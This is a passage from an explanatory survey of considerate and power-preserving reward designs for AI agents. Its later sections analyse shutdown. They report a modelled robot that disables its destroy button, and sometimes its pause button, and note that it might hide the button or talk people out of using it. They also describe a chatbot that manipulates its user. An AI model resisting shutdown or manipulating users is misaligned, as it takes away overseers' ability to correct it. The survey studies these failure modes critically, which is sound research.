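| Caring coefficient $\alpha_2$ | Where the agent leaves the key | Who can get it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Room 1, the closest | C, D | 40% |
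| 5 | Room 2 | A, B, C, D | 80% |
| 25 | Common area, far away | A, B, C, D, E | 100% |

Giving A and B access raises the share by 0.4. When $\alpha_2 = 1$, this is worth 0.4 points to the acting agent, which is less than it loses by taking a single step. When $\alpha_2 = 5$, it is worth two points, and the agent walks to Room 2. Going on to the common area would add only one more point, which is too little for the agent to continue. When $\alpha_2 = 25$, going on adds five points, and the agent continues to the common area.

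Agent E is the last to benefit because the common area is the only place E can go. When $\alpha_2 = 5$, the agent leaves E without a key even though a suitable place exists. If the designer used the worst case over skills instead of the average, every place that excludes E would score 0, and the agent would go to the common area at a much smaller coefficient.

Counting skills ignores inconvenience, as the truck's planner does. A key counts in full even if it is at the far end of the building. The paper combines the two ideas in another formula, which multiplies each usable skill by the value a person can expect from using it. It also mentions that a designer could give some skills a negative weight. For example, a negative weight on a deer's ability to eat the vegetables would give the agent a reason to build a fence.

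### The incentive never to finish

As a side effect of the considerate reward, the acting agent can avoid a penalty by never finishing. It receives the extra term only when it finishes, and that term is often negative because other people lose points while they work.

Suppose the robot and the next student each lose one point per step, the discount factor is 0.9, and her task takes 12 steps. Her discounted loss is about 7.2 points. With $\alpha_2 = 2$, a robot that finishes in one step gets −1 − 0.9 × 2 × 7.2, or about −14. A robot that stands in the kitchen forever gets −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −10. The robot therefore scores higher by staying, which prevents anyone else from cooking.

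Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen with the expected-return form under three conditions:

- There is no discounting (γ = 1).
- The agent's own reward is negative everywhere.
- Some policy is certain to finish eventually, wherever it starts.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best policy had some chance of never finishing. In those runs the agent would lose points forever, so with no discounting the policy's expected return would be minus infinity. A policy that is certain to finish has a finite return, even with the extra term included, so it would be better than the supposed best policy, which is impossible.

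The experiments meet these conditions because they use γ = 1 and penalize the agent for each step. Many practical systems would not, because discounting is common and designers often reward an agent only for success. A robot that earns 10 points for a meal and loses nothing by waiting would have no reason to leave if leaving carries a 12-point penalty. The skill version avoids this problem as long as all its weights are positive, because finishing then never reduces the reward.

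### Whose points count for more

The formulas add or compare the returns of different people, which makes sense only if a point means the same thing for everyone. Suppose one student's value function gives 100 points for a hot dinner and another's gives 1. The robot will put the first student's dinner ahead of almost anything the second student wants. Multiplying all of a person's rewards by 100 doesn't change how she behaves, so the robot can't discover the right scale by watching her. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call this a classic philosophical problem. A designer could correct for it with individual caring coefficients, but they concede that appropriate values may be hard to determine.

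One way around the problem is to measure everyone on the acting agent's own scale. The agent in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* does this by imagining itself in another's position. The paper tested the method with a robot and a cat that could injure each other when they collided. The robot earned a point for each step it stayed in working order, for up to 500 steps. The less weight it put on its own value, the less often it hurt the cat, though it also learned more slowly. The method suits physical harm, which is bad for both. It would fail in the Peanut kitchen, because a robot without an allergy would count the residue as harmless when it imagined itself in the student's place.

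*EMOTE* (Senadeera, George and colleagues, 2023) allows for agents with different preferences. A neural network changes the situation another agent faces as little as possible until the learning agent, in the altered situation, would do what the other agent did. If the other agent walks towards red pellets and the learning agent prefers green ones, the network should learn to swap the colours. The learning agent then uses its own value for the altered situation as its estimate of the other agent's value for the original one. In one of the games, the other agent is locked behind a door that only the learning agent can open, though doing so leaves the learning agent worse off. Senadeera and colleagues report that their estimates are more stable across different games and layouts than those of the earlier method they build on.

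This keeps the numbers in a similar range, so that one agent's values don't outweigh the other's. It does so by assuming that the other agent likes red pellets about as much as the learning agent likes green ones. That may be a reasonable default, but watching the other agent could not confirm it. The method also needs records of the other agent's actions, and the two agents must have enough in common for such swaps to exist.

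The Toronto group returned to combining several people's interests in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024). They present the same rewards as a step towards *pluralistic alignment*, which means making AI systems fit the values of many different people. They propose that a well-aligned agent should pursue its goals in a way that contributes to the whole group's welfare, and should protect other agents' ability to contribute to it too. By this standard, an agent preserves options for the sake of the group's welfare, and could remove an option if the group were better off without it.

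The 2024 paper has no new experiments, but it suggests two more ways to combine value functions. One is a *generalised Gini* rule, which gives larger weights to people with lower expected returns. In the corridor example, suppose the child with the longest walk has a weight of 3 and the others have a weight of 1. The weighted number of steps is 28 with the doll at position 2, 27 at position 3 and 29 at position 5. The doll therefore goes to position 3, which is between the best position for the average and the best position for the worst case.

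The other suggestion is to let members of a subgroup vote. A vote based only on how each person ranks the outcomes would avoid comparing scales, but it would treat a student who slightly prefers the low shelf the same as a student who can't reach the high shelf.

### Where the value functions come from

All of the group's experiments use small, deterministic grid worlds. In most of them, the acting agent knows the next agent's exact value function, and in the doll test it has only a handful of possible ones to consider. When a test needed value functions, the researchers usually got them by first training the other agents in the same grid. The simultaneous test required so much computation that they removed the option of carrying extra materials.

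In the preprint, the researchers say they have not tried to work out how to obtain a realistic set of value functions or how to compute with one. They suggest watching the environment, running simulations and crowdsourcing as possible sources for the set.

Related methods have gone further in some respects. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) extended attainable utility preservation to large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off according to simple rules. The method avoided many side effects there using a single randomly generated auxiliary goal, but its penalty measures the agent's own abilities. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave consideration for others in such worlds to future work. The helper in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* needs no value functions because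 it learns from observation alone, but it has no task of its own to weigh against the other agent's options.

The assumption that other people's policies are fixed would also be hard to maintain outside a grid. The preprint acknowledges that people rarely take turns as neatly as its agents do, but suggests that a household robot working while the residents are out comes close. Even then, the residents may change their habits in response to the robot. A student who finds the oven warm every evening may start baking every evening, and the value function the robot learned for her last month will no longer describe what she does.

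## Choosing which goals to count and how much

Changing only the goal distribution, the weights a designer gives to other people's possible goals, can change what a robot does.

Suppose a landlord's robot is moving a wardrobe across a room where a student is working. Her lamp has 100 dimmer settings, including off, and the door is either open or shut, so the room has 200 states. On one route the wardrobe hits the lamp and leaves it permanently off, and on the other it bends the door frame and leaves the door permanently shut. The penalty for each accident is the share of states that the student can no longer reach. This is relative reachability, calculated with her abilities and no discounting.

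With the lamp broken, she can reach only 2 of the 200 states, so the penalty is 0.99. With the door jammed, she can reach 100, so the penalty is 0.5. The robot therefore takes the route that jams the door and shuts her in. It would do the same if she never used the lamp, because the calculation doesn't include what she cares about.

If the designer describes the lamp as simply on or off, the room has four states, each accident leaves two of them, and both penalties are 0.5. In general, with $m$ lamp settings and $n$ door positions, the penalty is $1 - 1/m$ for breaking the lamp and $1 - 1/n$ for jamming the door. If the designer keeps the simple lamp but records ten door positions, from shut to wide open, the penalty for jamming the door rises to 0.9. The robot then breaks the lamp instead, although the room and the student are the same in all three cases.

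### Random goals

Even goals drawn at random, as in the first version of attainable utility preservation, depend on how the designer describes the room.

Suppose each of the 200 states gets a random reward between 0 and 1, and the student goes to the best state she can reach and stays there. The best of $k$ such rewards averages $k/(k+1)$, so her expected reward is 0.995 in the undamaged room, 0.990 with the door jammed and 0.667 with the lamp broken. The broken lamp is now about 67 times as harmful to her as the jammed door, compared with twice as harmful under equal weights. Someone with 100 random rewards to choose from can almost always find one close to 1, so a second hundred adds very little.

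The designer could instead draw one random reward for each lamp setting and another for each door position, and add them up. Breaking the lamp then lowers the best achievable reward by 0.49 on average, and jamming the door lowers it by 0.17, a ratio of about three to one. Neither random method is designed to favour the lamp, but the ratios they produce differ by a factor of more than 20. If the lamp had only two settings, breaking it and jamming the door would be equally bad under both methods.

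### One goal from an autoencoder

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* tested the narrowest possible distribution, a single goal that a neural network had derived from images. The Game of Life worlds in its tests came from a test suite called SafeLife. When *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced it, the paper noted that penalties based on reachability or attainable utility needed more research before they could work in large, changing worlds. SafeLife has billions of states, and an agent would need far too much experience to learn how well it could do by a random reward function over all of them. The researchers found a goal that was easier to learn:

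1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps and recorded what it saw.
2. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it, learned to reduce each view to one number. This number became the auxiliary reward.
3. The agent spent a million steps learning how much of this reward it could obtain from each situation.
4. It then trained on its task for 3.9 million steps, with a penalty for changing that amount.

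The tasks were to create grey cells in marked areas or remove red ones, and the task reward did not depend on green cells. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the patterns of green cells at the end of a run with those that would have developed without the agent.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28% | Higher |
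| Create grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The researchers also tried a goal from a random formula instead of an autoencoder. It reduced side effects by 48% in the task with yellow cells, but only slightly in the others. So the goal's source matters even when a designer uses just one arbitrary goal. With a simpler penalty on every cell that differed from its starting value, the agent caused fewer side effects than with the autoencoder's goal in two of the tasks, but earned less reward. In the task with yellow cells, where the world changes on its own, it usually earned none.

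It is surprising that one arbitrary goal works at all. The researchers suspect, as Turner and colleagues did after the gridworld tests, that an accident that harms one goal usually harms many others. They could not fully explain their results, though. Adding auxiliary goals in the earlier gridworlds had reduced side effects without harming the task, so the results with four and eight goals surprised them.

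If the claimed correlation holds, the choice of goals matters little when an accident harms nearly all of them. It matters a great deal in the student's room, where someone can still leave if the lamp is broken and still read if the door is jammed. If an autoencoder had to reduce photographs of the room to one number, that number would probably track brightness, which affects almost every pixel. The robot, relying on that number, would then protect the lamp and jam the door.

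### Listing what people might want

A designer who knows something about the student can list her likely goals. "Have enough light to read" is one goal whether one dimmer setting satisfies it or 60 do, so describing the lamp as having more or fewer settings no longer changes the result.

The goals on the list still need weights, and the robot's decision can change if they are weighted by importance as well as probability. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the student will want to read this evening and a 30% chance that she will want to go out. If only probability counts, the expected harm is 0.7 for breaking the lamp and 0.3 for jamming the door, so the robot jams the door. If being unable to go out is five times as bad for her as being unable to read, the expected harm of jamming the door rises to 1.5, so the robot breaks the lamp.

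Rare emergencies show why the weight given to a goal should depend on how bad it would be to fail as well as how likely the goal is. If the chance of a fire is one in 10,000, and being trapped in one is 100,000 times as bad as a missed evening of reading, the possibility of fire adds as much expected harm to the jammed door as ten missed evenings. That is more than all the other goals combined, although the student will almost certainly never need to escape.

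*Anticipatory Planning for Performant Long-Lived Robot in Large-Scale Home-Like Environments* (2024) describes a household robot that tries to minimise the effort of its current task plus the expected effort of the tasks that will follow. A side effect counts to the extent that it makes later tasks harder. The robot uses a learned model to estimate this future effort because calculating it exactly would take too long. Like the future-task reward, this method protects only the robot's own future tasks.

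### Asking a language model for the list

Language models can suggest goals that a designer would forget. *Anticipate & Act* (2025) asked three models to predict a household's upcoming tasks and gave the predictions to a planner, which treated them as joint goals. In 500 trials with tasks from a household dataset, PaLM, now an old model, missed about 36% of the tasks. In another test, a model that had seen the household's weekly routine predicted most of Monday's tasks after an unexpected change and added two more, setting up a laptop and preparing clean clothes.

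*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) looks for goals that a person left out of her instructions. Its prompts give a model formal descriptions of the person's problem and the robot's, the plan she gave the robot, and answers to some questions. The model must then list everything the person might have wanted. *AssistanceZero* (2025) suggests training assistants on a broader source, a large curated dataset of tasks that people might want to solve.

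These lists come without weights, but Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) rank the possibilities in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*. After each round of conversation with a user, a language model proposes sets of goals the user might have, such as "vanilla cake for 12, no dairy", and removes those that no longer seem plausible. It then compares the remaining sets in pairs. The likelier set gets two win points and the other gets two loss points. If both seem equally likely, each gets one win point, and if both seem equally unlikely, each gets one loss point. A set's score is its win points divided by its total points, so a set that wins three comparisons and loses one scores 6/(6+2), or 0.75.

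Ma and colleagues report that tracking goals this way matched users' intentions better than methods without it in shopping, household and coding tasks. Another language model judged the results, and the researchers checked its judgements against people's. They don't claim that the method finds the best answer. Their scores can't be used directly as weights for a penalty, because the scores of all the sets need not add up to 1 and they represent how plausible a goal is, not how much it matters. The method requires a conversation, so it can't help with a bystander who hasn't arrived.

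A generated list can also bring back the problem with the dimmer. Suppose a model lists ten things the student might want to do, and nine of them are variations on reading: a novel, the news, a recipe and so on. With equal weights, the broken lamp counts as a loss of 0.9 and the jammed door as a loss of 0.1. A model could easily produce such a list. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) let a language-model agent choose its own goals in an open-ended environment, and found that the agent was sensitive to the wording of its prompt and kept generating the same tasks. Because those goals were the agent's own, this is only indirect evidence about lists of other people's goals. Still, a designer would be wise to merge similar goals and check whether the robot's decision changes when the prompt is reworded.

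### Inferring preferences from the state of the room

A robot can also learn what people care about from how they have left a place. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that when a robot arrives in a home, the people who live there have already arranged it to suit themselves. If a vase stands unbroken in the middle of a busy room, they have probably been walking around it, which suggests that they care about it.

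Their algorithm assumes that a person, Alice, acted for $T$ steps before the robot arrived. She usually chose better actions by her own reward, and chose more randomly when the differences were small. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of broken vases, and θ stands for the weights. The probability of finding the room in state $s_0$ is the sum over every past that could have led to it:

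$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} p(\text{past} \mid \theta)$$

The algorithm looks for the θ that is most probable given the observed state and a prior belief about θ. It starts with a guess, simulates the possible pasts, and adjusts the weights to make the most likely of those pasts more probable. The robot then acts on the sum of Alice's inferred reward and the reward for its own task.

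In small grid worlds, Shah and colleagues compared this with two penalties. One applied to any change in the features, and the other was relative reachability.

| Test | Penalty on changes | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the way to a door | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Avoid a moving toy train | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Work out that Alice collects apples | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
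| Use a battery to keep the train running, without being told to | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase that was never in Alice's way | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the train test, the robot with a penalty on changes broke the train at once, because this kept the train in the same place. In the battery test, the train was running and one of two batteries was missing. The algorithm inferred both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she didn't want batteries, since either preference would explain this state. Both penalties counted using up a battery as damage. Inferring preferences has a clear advantage here, because it can distinguish losses people want from losses they don't.

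The algorithm failed in the last test, where Alice's shortest path never went near the vase. The vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so the algorithm gave it a weight close to zero, and the robot broke it. When the algorithm was not given Alice's starting position, it included paths on which she would have had to avoid the vase, and the robot avoided it.

The assumed length of Alice's past, $T$, also matters. If $T$ is too short, many goals could have produced the current state, and the algorithm remains uncertain about which one she had. If $T$ is too long, the algorithm still learns what to avoid, because a vase that has survived longer is stronger evidence that she took care not to break it. But it becomes worse at inferring what Alice wants done. For example, if she collected only two apples in an assumed 100 steps, it infers that she can't have wanted them much.

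In the student's room, a lamp that stands undamaged in the narrow gap between the desk and the window is good evidence that people protect it. The door could be like the faraway vase. If nobody has ever done anything that could have jammed it, its good condition isn't evidence of how much people need it, and the robot may give it no weight. Shah and colleagues give the more extreme example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people need but did not put there, so the algorithm wouldn't infer that they want it.

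The experiments relied on hand-chosen features and an exact model of how the world works. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced these with learned networks, one that extracts features and others that simulate human actions backwards in time. In a physics simulator, the algorithm reproduced a skill from a single state of an agent performing it well. This made the method practical for more complex environments, but it still infers what past occupants wanted. If the last tenant worked at night and the next is a baker who leaves before dawn, the method will overestimate how much the baker needs the lamp.

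### Non-obstruction

In 2020, Alex Turner proposed a condition that has no weights. Switching an AI on should leave a person no worse off for any goal in some set $\mathcal{G}$, compared with leaving it off. He called this *non-obstruction*:

$$V_P^{\text{pol}(P)}(\text{on}) \;\ge\; V_P^{\text{pol}(P)}(\text{off}) \quad \text{for every goal } P \in \mathcal{G}$$

Here $\text{pol}(P)$ is the policy the person would follow if $P$ were her goal, and $V_P$ is the return she could then expect, measured by $P$. The comparison covers everything the AI would do once turned on, including any help. Turner meant this as a way to understand why people want an AI they can correct, and did not expect an AI to calculate it.

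If the set of goals includes both reading and going out, the landlord's robot can't take either route. It has to find another one, make up for the damage or leave the wardrobe where it is. A gain on one goal can't compensate for a loss on another. An AI that improved 199 goals by ten points each but made one goal a point worse would fail.

A very broad set of goals makes the condition hard to satisfy, because the loss of any one goal breaks it. If every one of the 200 states is a goal, any permanent damage to the lamp or the door breaks the condition, unless the robot provides another way to reach the lost states. Even moving the wardrobe breaks it if the student might want the wardrobe back and can't move it herself. And every AI fails if the set includes the goal that nobody should ever switch on an AI. Turner allowed for a small tolerance, which excuses a little wasted electricity but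 not the loss of a whole goal. A smaller set makes the condition achievable, but the designer then has to choose which goals to include, and the others don't count at all.

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) analysed non-obstruction in a model where an AI acts, a person may ask it to shut down, and the AI either complies or doesn't. They considered possible changes in the person's values, each paired with the resulting change in her behaviour. The AI is non-obstructive if, after every such change, she does at least as well on average as she would if it shut down.

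They proved that this is equivalent to two requirements. The AI must be *obedient*, meaning it is certain to shut down if its user asks, even when she normally wouldn't ask. It must also ensure that she is *vigilant*, meaning she asks it to shut down whenever, given what she knows, she would be better off if it did. The result covers only changes in her values that don't make her less vigilant.

The two requirements are sufficient because if she always asks the AI to stop when continuing would be worse, and it always stops, she can't expect to do worse than under shutdown. They are necessary because if the AI might disobey or let her vigilance lapse, there are possible values for which that failure would be arbitrarily bad. Such values exist because the set of possible values is so broad, which is also why the requirements are so strict.

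An AI can know what someone wants and still fail to meet this standard. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and does the opposite of what she asks. It also works out whether she would be better off without it, and shuts down if so. This suits her current values. But if she came to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot's behaviour would be worth −1 to her, compared with 0 for shutdown.

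Carey and Everitt's version of the condition has a gap because it compares keeping the AI running with shutting it down, not with never having switched it on. A robot that hid all the food where only it could find it would meet the condition, since the student would be worse off if it were then shut down. They therefore consider also requiring that shutting the AI down never leave the person below a neutral level of wellbeing. They suggest that attainable utility preservation and the future-task reward might promote this without knowledge of the person's exact values, although both need auxiliary goals. The theorem also doesn't protect a student who can't give orders to her landlord's robot.

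### Is any distribution neutral?

Some comparisons don't depend on how the goals are weighted. Breaking the lamp and jamming the door can't be better for the student's options than breaking the lamp alone, because with only the lamp broken she can still reach every state she could reach if the door were jammed too.

The choice between breaking the lamp and jamming the door shut is different, because each leaves her an option that the other removes. If the lamp is broken, she can still have the door open with the lamp off, and if the door is jammed, she can still have light with the door shut. Breaking the lamp does no harm if the designer puts all the weight on the first of these goals, and jamming the door does none if all the weight is on the second. Whenever two outcomes differ in this way, some weights favour one and some favour the other, so a distribution that ranks them is not neutral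 between the people who would want them.

Not knowing the student's goals doesn't settle which things should get equal weight, even if equal weights are meant to express no view about her. Suppose a fault removes every lamp setting above 25 watts on a scale from 0 to 100. With equal weight on each watt, she has lost 75% of the range. If perceived brightness increases with the square root of power, she has lost only 50% with equal weight on each step of perceived brightness. Using the most detailed description that physics allows wouldn't help, because most states would then differ only in details like the arrangement of dust. Adding up her abilities over all goals, without claiming that any of them is likely, still requires a decision about which goals to treat as separate.

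The designer therefore needs evidence about people, though not necessarily a complete distribution of their goals. In the wardrobe example, the designer only needs to know whether losing the use of the door would be worse for the student than losing the lamp. If most plausible weights lead to the same choice, the exact numbers don't matter. If they don't, the robot should probably look for a third route or ask someone.

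Records of how often people use the lamp and the door are evidence of how likely people are to pursue each goal, and a designer can test a proposed distribution by checking whether it predicts later use. The records are poor evidence of importance, because people hardly ever use some things that matter a lot, such as a fire escape. Asking people which loss they would rather accept is a better way to measure importance. Most would presumably give up a reading lamp for a month to avoid one night locked in. Records also reflect only what people were able to do. If a step at the entrance has always kept wheelchair users out of the building, they won't appear in the records, and a robot that relies on those records will give no weight to keeping a newly built ramp clear.

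## An objective that counts attainable goals without guessing the real one

In the wardrobe example, the robot needs evidence about which of the student's goals matter, and that evidence may be poor or missing. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a robot that never forms a view about which goal a person has. The robot has no task of its own and aims only to increase people's power, meaning their ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives revised formulas from explicit axioms and takes inspiration from Amartya Sen's capability approach to welfare. Heitzig and Potham's working hypothesis is that such a robot could be useful as well as safe.

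### From one goal to a number of bits

A goal here is a set of states, such as all the states in which the student has an omelette. Her *capability* for a goal $g$ in state $s$ is

$$C(s,g) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g\\ 0 & \text{if everything has ended outside } g\\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[C(s',g)] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $s'$ is the next state. This is the discounted probability that she attains the goal. With γ = 0.9, an even chance of finishing an omelette in four steps gives a capability of 0.33.

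Reachability is similar, but it assumes that the student acts as well as she can. Capability depends on what the robot will do and on its model of what the student would do if she had a given goal, including her habits and mistakes.

Her *individual power* combines her capabilities for all the goals she might have:

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

Heitzig and Potham argue for an exponent ζ of 2. Without discounting, three goals could give these results:

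| Chances of attaining the three goals | Sum of squares | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 bit |
| 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.58 bits |
| 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.42 bits |

If the student is equally likely to have any of the three goals, her chance of getting what she wants is two thirds in every row. With an exponent of 1, all three rows would score 1 bit. The exponent of 2 therefore adds a preference for reliable options on top of the average chance of success.

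### Where the preference for reliability comes from

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from conditions on how power should depend on capabilities:

- *Neutrality and independence:* the names of the goals don't matter, and a goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which of them offers more power. If power also rises smoothly with each capability, it must depend on a sum $\sum_g f(C(s,g))$ for some increasing function $f$.
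- *Unreachable goals:* adding a goal that the person cannot attain changes nothing, so $f(0) = 0$.
- *Reliability preference:* moving some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. This makes $f$ curve upwards.
- *Delay invariance:* if a delay shrinks all capabilities by the same factor, the ranking of situations stays the same. This makes $f$ a power of $C$, with an exponent above 1.
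- *Additivity:* power over two unrelated parts of life is the sum of the power over each. This produces the logarithm.

Delay invariance excludes functions such as $f(x) = x + x^3$, which also curves upwards. Under this function, one certain goal scores 2 and two goals with a 60% chance each score 1.63 in total, so the certain goal scores higher. If a delay cuts every capability to a tenth, the scores become 0.101 and 0.120, and the order reverses. With squares, the certain goal scores higher in both cases. As an example of additivity, a student with three possible dinners and two possible ways to get to work has six combinations, and log₂ 6 = log₂ 3 + log₂ 2.

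The reliability axiom is the most open to dispute. It does fit some cases. Someone who can choose between soup and salad seems to have more power than someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, one for soup or salad and one for toast or omelette, and the formula gives the first person 1 bit and the second 0. But suppose the student has a 50% chance of being able to read this evening and a 50% chance of being able to go out. By the same axiom, she gains power if the chance for reading rises to 90% and the chance for going out falls to 10%, because the sum of squares rises from 0.5 to 0.82. That is a bad trade if she may need to leave in an emergency, but the formula gives both goals the same weight.

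The argument for an exponent of exactly 2 rests on symmetry. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A person who can bring about any of them has 2 bits, and a person who gets the same outcome whatever she does has 0. If chance alone picks the outcome, an exponent of 2 gives her −2 bits, as far below zero as full control is above it. This symmetry isn't evidence about how much people value reliability.

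### How this differs from empowerment

Goal-based power and empowerment both equal $\log_2 k$ bits when a person can bring about any of $k$ outcomes with certainty and every outcome is a possible goal. Heitzig and Potham prove that for a single choice by a perfectly rational person, power with an exponent of 1 is never lower than empowerment.

Suppose a food dispenser has a soup button and a salad button, and each delivers the right dish 90% of the time and the wrong one 10% of the time. The student's empowerment is 0.53 bits, and her power is 0.85 bits with an exponent of 1 and 0.70 bits with an exponent of 2. If someone swaps the wires without telling her, her empowerment is still 0.53 bits, because the buttons influence the outcome as much as before. But her chance of getting the dish she wants falls to 10%, so her power with an exponent of 2 falls to −5.6 bits.

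Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig, give an example in which empowerment and goal-based power favour different assistants. A person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The first assistant lets her flip one of seven irrelevant switches, or none, at each step, but blocks all four goals. The second freezes the switches and lets her attain any one of the goals. She has 8³ = 512 possible sequences of events with the first assistant, or 9 bits of empowerment, and 13 sequences with the second, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment would therefore give her the switches. Her goal-based power is 2 bits with the second assistant, and she has none with the first.

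The measures differ less in ordinary cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 situations each, and ranked the situations by empowerment and by a score that rises with goal-based power. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.58, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Every outcome in these environments was a possible goal, so there were no irrelevant details to influence, which favours agreement.

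Goal-based power avoids the problem with the switches only if the designer leaves them off the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list can distort the result, for instance by containing many variations of one goal. They suggest treating every possible continuation of events as a goal instead. In the switch example, this would give about 9.2 bits for the switches and 4.8 for the useful assistant, so the robot would make the same mistake as one that maximises empowerment.

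### Several people, over time

Helping one person can harm another. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a preprint in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment measurably reduced a bystander's in 27% to 56% of the environments tested. Heitzig and Potham's robot counts everyone in its model, whether or not it serves them:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

$I_h$ is the power of person $h$, and ξ sets how strongly the robot favours people who have little power. With ξ = 1, two students with 1 bit of power each give a sum of ½ + ½ = 1, so P is 0. If one of them loses her last choice and falls to 0 bits, her term alone is 1, so the sum is above 1 and P is negative, however much the other student gains.

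This protection is weaker in larger groups. For three students with 1 bit each, the sum is 1.5. If the robot takes away one student's last choice and raises the other two to 3 bits each, the sum falls to 1.25 and P rises. To protect a person's last bit against any gains by $n$ others who also start with 1 bit, ξ must be at least $\log_2(n+1)$, which is about 20 for a million people.

Similar formulas combine P over time and over uncertain futures into a long-term score, $L$. They lead the robot to prefer steady power to fluctuating power, and predictable power to gambles. The robot chooses actions with higher scores more often but doesn't always choose the highest-scoring one. Heitzig and Potham designed it this way because they expect their measure to miss some aspects of power and want to limit the damage from maximizing it.

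$L$ rewards gains as well as penalising losses, so it needs no baseline, but it also lets the robot take options from one person to give more to others. Heitzig and Potham mention a more modest use, as a limit on a robot that assists a particular user. Such a robot could take only actions expected to keep people's total power at or above its present level in the long run.

### Menus, confirmations and commitments

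Heitzig and Potham work out what the robot would do in several simple situations. In one, it decides how many options to offer a person who sometimes makes mistakes. She picks the item she wants from a menu of $k$ with probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+k-1)$, where a higher β means fewer mistakes. The best menu then has about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$ items, which is 19 when β = 3 and ζ = 2.

| Items on the menu | Chance that she picks what she wants | Power |
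|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits |
| 40 | 34% | 2.21 bits |

The robot limits the menu, whereas one that maximises empowerment would offer as many options as possible. But the student still gets the wrong item almost half the time, which most people would not expect from a measure that favours reliability. With an exponent of 10, the robot would offer her only two items.

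The robot also asks for confirmation. Suppose a person wants it to do either A or B and answers wrongly 10% of the time. If she contradicts herself, the process starts again. With a discount factor of 0.99, her capability is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two, so it asks once. The 2025 version of the model used the same numbers but counted the delay differently, and its robot asked twice.

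This calculation assumes that the robot cares only about her current power. A robot that also cares about her later power would ask more often, because an irreversible action ends her ability to choose. It would still obey eventually, because she could not attain either goal if it never did.

Commitments help people predict what the robot will do. Heitzig and Potham give an example in which a person wants either task A or task B and the robot has two buttons. If the robot just does A, her chances of getting A and B are 1 and 0, and her power is 0 bits. If it leaves the buttons unlabelled, she has to guess, so each chance is 0.5 and her power is −1 bit. If it labels the buttons and commits to following the labels, a rational person can get either task, and her power is 1 bit.

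The 2026 paper proves a more general result, assuming one perfectly rational person, a robot that always picks the best action, and goals that don't depend on whether the robot commits. If the robot can bind itself to any fixed plan, it never does worse by committing to the plan it would have followed anyway. In practice, the robot could not explain a complicated plan in full, so it would have to decide which parts to communicate.

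### The pause button and the destroy button

The most troubling result concerns a robot that can enable or disable its own pause and destroy buttons. In the model, one person can attain more goals with the robot's help than without it. A working button adds a little to her power, because she might want the robot to be on or off. She loses the robot's help for a while if she pauses it, and permanently if she destroys it. The robot assumes that at each step she will use each working button with a fixed probability.

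For most settings of the model, the robot leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button. In an example from the 2025 paper, she can attain 100 goals with the robot's help and has a 1% chance of using each button at each step. The robot then never leaves both buttons working, and it disables both only if she could attain about one goal without its help. If her chance of using the destroy button falls to 0.1%, the robot leaves that button working too, provided she could attain at least 92 goals without its help.

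The objective can also lead the robot to disable its pause button. In the 2026 paper's numerical example, the robot keeps the button working only if the chance that the person will use it at each step is below about one in eleven. The robot has more reason to prevent a pause the more it expects people to want one.

Disabling the destroy button can be reasonable, because someone might press it by accident, or one person might destroy a robot on which many others depend. A pause is also enough to stop harm in progress, as long as it works and nobody is tricked into ending it. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether refusing destruction is undesirable, because the robot does so only when this increases people's total power by the robot's measure.

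That defence relies on the robot's measure being right, and people most need to switch a robot off when its measure is wrong. A robot that greatly overestimates its own usefulness has more reason to disable both buttons. Unlike the machine in an assistance game, a robot with this objective forms no beliefs about what a person wants, so it can't learn from her attempt to stop it that it is working against her goals. It also fails the standard of obedience in Carey and Everitt's analysis, since it isn't certain to shut down when its user asks.

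This is not acceptable in a proposal meant to be safe unless people have a means of shutdown that the robot cannot disable. Even then, the robot would have a reason to hide the button or persuade people not to use it. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume that at any step it might break down or become corrupted, and count people's power as a loss while it is corrupted. This change could give the robot a reason to keep a means of shutdown available, but they don't work out whether the change would affect the result for the destroy button.

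### A key and a locked door

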